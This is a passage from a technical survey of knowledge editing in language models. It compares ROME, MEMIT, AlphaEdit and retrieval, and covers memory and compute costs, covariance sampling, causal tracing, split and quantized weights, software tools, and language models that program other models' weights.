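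ROME's formula does not prevent large relative changes in weak directions, because it weighs an error only by its absolute size. But such a change does harm only if later layers respond to that direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is about fragility, and that weak directions may not carry important information.

In their measurements for ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes went with worse scores on edit questions, unrelated questions and consequences, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.96. AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship. These correlations do not establish that larger changes cause the damage. They compare only a few stages in a growing series of edits, and both damage and relative change could increase along the series without one causing the other.

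For single edits, R_k exceeded 1 in at least 99.9% of directions in most of the measured layers, including with ROME, even though most single edits leave a model's general abilities almost intact. A threshold of 1 therefore cannot distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. The average change in output for single edits to Llama 3.1 was identical to two decimal places for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit in layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. These methods write different updates and should not agree so exactly, so part of the measured change may have come from something other than the edits.

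*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* instead linked the decline to damage in a matrix's strongest directions. Both explanations could be right, since that study analysed the weights and Ren and colleagues analysed the outputs. Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis that depends on several assumptions.

### Editing weights or retrieving text

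SCR did better than every weight-editing method in Ren and colleagues' main comparisons, though some of the same researchers proposed SCR. Cohen and colleagues provide some independent support, having found that a new fact in the prompt carried over to related questions better than a ROME edit did. But retrieval adds a step that can fail. For example, a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not mention Prince, so a search for similar text might miss a stored fact about him.

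Slocum and colleagues' prompted model gave up false facts under pressure, but this is weaker evidence against retrieval than it first seems. The results depended heavily on how a fact entered the context. A system prompt had the weakest effect, and documents returned by a simulated web search had the strongest. The tests also used false facts. When someone is correcting an outdated fact, it is less of a problem if the model checks the correction against other evidence, provided that evidence is up to date.

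The main practical advantage of editing weights is faster answers. An edited model runs exactly as fast as the original, while SCR has to search its store and process a longer prompt for every question. Adding a fact is faster with SCR, so which method takes less time overall depends on how often facts change and how many questions people ask. A weight edit also stays with the model when others download it and write their own prompts, whereas a separate store of text does not.

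Ren and colleagues allow that weight editing may still work under carefully limited conditions or with better ways of restricting the updates. It also remains useful for its original scientific purpose of testing how models recall facts, which retrieval cannot do.

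## Software, memory and computing time for large models

Editing a large model requires memory for its weights and for the key covariance C, and computing time to search for a value. The weights usually determine what hardware is needed. *OneEdit* (2024), a system for managing edits, reports that ROME needs at least 30 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. At four bytes each, the weights take up 28 of those gigabytes, so storing them in two bytes each would nearly halve the requirement.

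The search for a value adjusts only one vector, so it doesn't need the gradients and optimizer state for individual weights that make full training take much more memory. The whole model still has to be in memory, however. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which leaves 20 gigabytes for everything else on two 80-gigabyte GPUs.

### The size of the key covariance

The size of C grows with the square of the MLP's width. The table compares it with the down-projection that it protects.

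| Model | MLP width | Down-projection, 16-bit | C, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 0.02 GB | 0.16 GB |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.13 GB | 1.07 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 0.12 GB | 0.82 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,672 | 0.47 GB | 3.29 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 1.74 GB | 11.34 GB |

ROME edits one layer and needs only one matrix C, which is small compared with the model. Methods that edit several layers need one such matrix for each layer. Editing five layers of the 405-billion-parameter Llama with MEMIT would need 57 gigabytes for these matrices. During a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit keeps two matrices of this size per layer, its projection and its record of earlier keys, which take 33 gigabytes for five layers of Llama 3 70B. All of these matrices can stay in the computer's main memory, because only the final update uses them.

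The covariance matrix C stays the same from one ROME edit to the next, so the code can factorize it once and reuse the result. AlphaEdit must solve a new linear system for every update. *EvoEdit* (2025) points out that the time this takes grows with the cube of the model's width, so it is eight times as long in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B version, which is half as wide. It replaces the system with a smaller one.

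Shi and colleagues computed C in 32-bit numbers even when they edited the model in 16-bit, which avoids a rounding problem. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only about eight binary digits, so once a running total is 256 times as large as the next contribution, adding that contribution doesn't change the total. A sum over many thousands of keys would therefore stop growing before all the keys were added.

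### How much text the covariance needs

Each sampled key k adds the rank-one matrix kkᵀ to C, so m keys give C a rank of at most m. If there are fewer keys than coordinates, some direction is orthogonal to all of them. C maps that direction to zero and therefore has no inverse.

This is also a practical problem, as the two-dimensional example shows. If the sample contained only the key (1, 0), an edit for the subject's key (1, 1) could use the row (0, 1) and leave (1, 0) undisturbed. The edit would appear to have no side effects, but only because the sample missed the key (0, 1), which the edit would disturb badly.

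Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, measured how many precomputed keys are enough for editing. They report that the original MEMIT procedure collects about 44 million keys per layer. On one 48-gigabyte A6000 GPU, collecting them took 1.5 hours per layer for GPT-2 XL, 6 hours for GPT-J and 8 hours for Llama 2 7B. Preparing all the layers that MEMIT edits took 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama 2 7B.

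Meng and colleagues give their sample size as 100,000. The two figures agree if each sample is a passage averaging 440 tokens rather than a single key. The same procedure would then give Llama 3 70B about 1,500 keys per coordinate, compared with 3.5 from 100,000 single keys. Anyone reusing a settings file should check whether its sample size counts passages or keys.

Gupta and colleagues tested samples at increasing multiples of the theoretical minimum, which is roughly one key per coordinate. At the minimum, edits worked less well, and in Llama 2 the matrix sometimes had no inverse because some keys were not independent of the others. Twice the minimum gave nearly the same scores as the full sample in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Llama 2 needed more for MEMIT, and for batches of fewer than ten facts it also needed a small extra term to make the matrix invertible. Ten times the minimum reliably gave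 results close to those from the full sample in Llama 2, so Gupta and colleagues recommend that amount for a new model.

For Llama 3 70B, ten times the minimum is 286,720 keys. If time grows in proportion to model size, as Gupta and colleagues say, the full sample would take about 80 hours per layer at their processor's speed, and this smaller sample about half an hour. Their totals for several layers equal the time per layer multiplied by the number of layers, which suggests that the code rereads all the text for each layer. A single pass produces keys in every layer, so collecting them together would save most of that time.

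The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and Gupta and colleagues did not test long sequences of edits or general ability. A poor estimate of C would do the most harm in those two areas, so a larger sample is worth a few extra hours.

### The cost of a causal trace

Tracing every state of a 20-token prompt in an 80-layer model, with ten samples of noise, takes

80 × 20 × 10 = 16,000 restoration runs

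These runs process 320,000 tokens, so tracing one prompt in Llama 3 70B takes more computation than collecting the recommended sample for C.

Restoring activations after layer 40 doesn't change the first 40 layers of the corrupted run, so the code can start from a saved state and compute only the layers above. Averaged over all layers, this halves the computation. Tracing only the subject's tokens and the last token reduces it further.

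Batching processes many restoration runs as rows of one input. It does the same arithmetic, but the processor reads each weight from memory once per batch instead of once per run. For short prompts, reading the weights takes most of the time, so batching can be much faster.

Attribution patching estimates the effects instead of measuring them. If g is the gradient of the outcome with respect to one state in the corrupted run, then

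estimated effect = (clean state − corrupted state) · g

One backward pass gives g for every layer and token. With ten noise samples, the method needs one clean run, ten corrupted runs and ten backward passes, for a total of 21 passes instead of 16,000.

Attribution patching assumes that the outcome changes linearly as the state moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. Suppose the outcome is a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and restoring a state raises x from −4 to 4. The probability rises from 0.018 to 0.982, a gain of 0.964. The gradient at −4 is 0.0177, so attribution patching estimates a gain of 8 × 0.0177, or 0.14. Measuring the effect on x would give the correct answer, 8. This is another reason to use a difference between raw scores, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, instead of a probability.

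Some error remains even with raw scores, because attention and normalization inside the network are also nonlinear. If an attention head attends very little to the subject in the corrupted run, its gradient can be close to zero even though restoring the subject would make the head attend to it. Errors should be worst for whole residual-stream states, which change a lot when noise hides the subject. The method also misses joint effects, since its estimate for ten layers together is the sum of ten separate estimates. It is best used to shortlist states, then test them by actually restoring them.

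### The time for each edit

Shi and colleagues report how long 10,000 CounterFact edits took on A100 processors.

| Method | GPT-J | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 0.48 hours | 0.36 hours |
| ROME, one edit after another | 12.29 hours | 37 hours |
| MEMIT | 9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| JEEP, Shi and colleagues' method | 3.3 hours | 3.6 hours |

ROME took 4.4 seconds per edit in GPT-J and 13.3 in LLaMA. The models are almost the same size, so the gap must come mainly from something else, such as the code or the numerical precision. Shi and colleagues attribute MEMIT's shorter time in LLaMA to 16-bit arithmetic.

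The search for each value probably takes most of the time, since it runs the model forwards and backwards 20 times or more. If this time grows with model size, one edit to a 70-billion-parameter model would take between one and two minutes. A search that uses the original weights does not depend on the other facts, so several machines can split a long list of facts.

These figures suggest that choosing a layer by full tracing saves little or no time over choosing it by test edits. Testing 100 facts at every fourth layer of an 80-layer model takes 2,000 edits, or roughly 28 to 74 hours. Tracing 100 prompts in full would take about 58 hours at the speed of Gupta and colleagues' processor, or 29 if the code reuses the lower layers, while attribution patching would take minutes. The processors differ, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

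### Editing a matrix split across devices

In the usual form of tensor parallelism, each device holds a slice of the key and the matching columns of the down-projection. It multiplies the two, and the devices add their results to get the layer's output:

Wk = W₁k₁ + W₂k₂ + … + Wₚkₚ

A rank-one edit divides in the same way. If Λ is the edit's column and r its row, device i adds

Λrᵢᵀ

to its part of the matrix. Each device needs the whole column but only its own slice of the row. For Llama 3 70B on four devices, that is 8,192 numbers for the column and 7,168 for the slice, and no device ever has to assemble the full matrix.

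The difficulty is in computing Λ and r, because both depend on the whole key. Code written for a single device can fail in several ways:

- Reading the input of the down-projection on one device gives only a quarter of the key. A covariance computed from that quarter leaves out how its coordinates vary with those on the other devices.
- Reading the output before the devices add their results gives a partial sum, so the gap between the new value and the current output is wrong.
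- Adding a trial offset on every device before the sum adds it four times.
- If each device computes a complete ROME update from its own slice, every device supplies the whole change, and the total is again four times too large.

The worked example from ROME's derivation illustrates the last error. The subject's key is (1, 1), the row is (0.25, 1), and the second coordinate of the output should rise by 2. If two devices each hold one coordinate of the key, the correct update makes the first contribute 0.4 and the second 1.6. If each device instead divides by only its own part of the dot product, each contributes 2 and the output rises by 4.

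To catch all these errors, one can run the split model on the subject after the edit and check that the layer's output, read after the sum, equals the new value. Making the same edit to a small model, once whole and once split, and comparing the results helps check the rest of the code.

### Quantized weights and separate adapters

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few levels, such as 16 in a 4-bit model. An edit usually changes each weight only slightly, so rounding can remove the change.

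Suppose the quantization levels are 0.01 apart and an edit adds 0.002 to every weight. In a quantized model, each weight already lies exactly on a level, so 0.020 becomes 0.022 and rounds back to 0.020, which erases the edit. If the editor changes the original weights before quantizing them, the edit pushes about a fifth of them over a rounding boundary, because the original values lie anywhere between levels. Each of those weights ends up 0.01 higher, so the average change is still 0.002, with some rounding noise.

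Models with 16-bit weights have a milder version of this problem. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a change of less than half that amount. These losses could accumulate over a long sequence of small edits. Adding all the edits to a 32-bit copy of the matrix and rounding once avoids this. For Llama 3 70B, the copy takes less than a gigabyte.

Another solution is to leave the matrix alone and compute the edit separately:

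output = Wk + Λ(r · k)

Storing the rank-one edit separately from the weights gives the same output as changing the weights, apart from rounding. The stored edit has the form of a rank-one LoRA adapter, so software that loads LoRA adapters for the down-projection can usually run it. The editor can compute the key and the value in the quantized model that people will use, without rounding the edit to that model's quantization levels.

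An adapter also makes an edit easy to switch off or to apply only for certain users, but it adds a little computation per token. In Llama 3 70B, one edit consists of 36,864 numbers, and 1,000 edits would add about 0.05% to the model's arithmetic. After about 6,400 edits, the vectors take up more memory than the matrix itself, and by then merging them is the better choice. Merging also makes sense when the model will run in software that doesn't support adapters.

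*OneEdit* saves the weight difference from each edit and later adds or subtracts it instead of searching again. This is safe for a single edit, or when the latest edit is removed first. Removing an earlier edit can damage later ones, because ROME computed them with the earlier edit in place. In the example of two successive ROME edits, subtracting the first edit would change the second subject's output from the intended (2, 2.6) to (2, 1).

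### Choosing software

Limited memory explains only part of the shortage of results for large models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, even though much more capable open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest engineering is part of the reason, because a researcher with enough processors still has to make the experiment work with split and quantized weights.

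The main tools differ in what they let a researcher do.

| Tool | What it permits | Largest model shown | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official ROME code | tracing, the search for a value, weight edits | 6B edited, 20B traced | editing scores |
| EasyEdit | many editing methods through one interface | 7B, in *OneEdit* | editing scores |
| TransformerLens | reading and changing activations, gradients, weight changes in its own version of the model | – | comparison with the original model |
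| NNsight with NDIF | reading and changing activations, gradients, weight updates, training | 405B | shapes and number formats, before a run |
| nnterp | the same as NNsight, with uniform names | size not given, over 50 variants | automatic tests when a model loads |
| Desai and colleagues' system | reading and steering activations | 70B | steering tests on three datasets |

The ROME code and EasyEdit are the most direct choices for a model that fits on one processor. Code can produce good editing scores and still be incorrect, as the faults in ROME's original formula show.

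TransformerLens rebuilds each type of model in a standard form, so the same research code works on all of them. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that every new architecture needs manual adaptation and that the rebuilt model can differ numerically from the original. An edit computed in TransformerLens therefore needs testing in the original model.

NNsight works on the original model code from Hugging Face, the library that distributes most open models. In a demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three inputs of a down-projection in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completed "The truth is the" with the opposite of what it would otherwise have written. Those inputs are coordinates of the key, so NNsight gives access to the vector that an editing method needs.

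NNsight can also send an experiment to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. NDIF splits Llama 3.1 405B across devices by tensor parallelism and sends the full experiment to every device, though each holds only its slice of the weights. Because many people use the same copy of a model, a ROME edit is best written as an adapter that acts only during the requests of the user who made it. Reading activations, computing gradients and changing an output are enough to implement such an edit.

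Working directly on the original code also has a disadvantage, because that code can change. Dumas describes an update to the Hugging Face library that made the layers of Qwen and Llama models return a plain array instead of a list with the array as its first item. Code that took the first item would then get only the first prompt of a batch, without raising an error. In a batched causal trace, it could restore one run and leave the others corrupted.

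nnterp adds common names and automatic tests to NNsight. When a model loads, it checks that outputs have the right shape, that interventions change the result and that skipping layers works as it should. These tests caught the Hugging Face change on the day it appeared. Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees. The uniform interface doesn't yet cover activations inside the MLP, so an editor has to read ROME's keys through the model's original names.

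*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes the newest system in the table. The system records activations and adds steering vectors while a model split across processors generates text at normal speed, and it ran Llama 3.1 70B on four 48-gigabyte processors. Recording one type of output for 1,500 tokens in all 80 layers takes about 2 gigabytes. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system was about 41 times as fast as a baseline that ran the model again for each layer. The speeds for larger models are less certain because the caption of a table comparing them in the paper still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results.

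This system would need several additions before it could make a ROME edit. It records only the newest token at each step, so it misses the subject's name in the prompt. It saves the MLP's outputs but not its keys. It also applies the same steering vector to every input, whereas a ROME adapter's output depends on the current key. Adding such an adapter would be a small change, because the system already changes activations in a split model.

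NNsight is the most complete starting point for a model too large for the ROME code. A sensible first step is to make the same edit to GPT-J with both tools, using consistent keys, and compare the key, the value and the edited layer's output. Any disagreement is much easier to investigate in GPT-J than in a 70-billion-parameter model spread over four processors.

### Language models that edit weights

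In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a language model could do some of this work itself. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, without gradient descent.

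According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, MIT researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics. Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python and run the small model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. It found that Qwen often repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit. It traced the loops to a direction in the outputs of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, to weaken that direction.

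| Test of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500, answers that reached the limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K, correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, instructions followed | 21.0% | 62.3% |

The share of MATH-500 answers that ended before the limit rose by 60 points and the score rose by 40, so ending the loops could account for the whole gain. Results from Gemma 3 270M support this, since that model rarely got into loops and Astra raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

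The edit is mathematically close to ROME's. Removing a direction u of length 1 from everything a matrix W produces gives

W' = W − u(Wᵀu)ᵀ

which is a rank-one change with column u and row Wᵀu. Astra changed only some of the weights in each layer, so its edit need not have had exactly this form. But *Self-WSP* (2026) also describes the most effective edit as the removal of a direction, computed from the model's activations.

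However, a ROME edit is meant to affect only one subject, while removing a direction affects every input that produces it, whatever the subject, which is an advantage when fixing a fault like looping. Astra did not have to teach Qwen a new fact, and the mathematics tests do not measure whether an edit would survive rewording or leave neighbouring facts unchanged, so the result is not evidence about factual editing at any model size.

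It is also unclear how much depended on Astra's understanding of the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a model may find a successful edit by search, and Astra could test its changes on practice problems. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that uses only forward passes, and applies it to dense models of up to 27 billion parameters. Hindustan Times quotes Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, as saying that Astra had probably learned the skill from people's earlier experiments.

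A direct test would ask a language model to edit a model's weights so that the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris, then score the edit on paraphrases and neighbouring landmarks. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that limits how many weights a model may change, gives some reason to expect difficulty with the landmarks. It found that language models could write small control networks from scratch but were not yet precise enough to repair a large language model without serious damage elsewhere.
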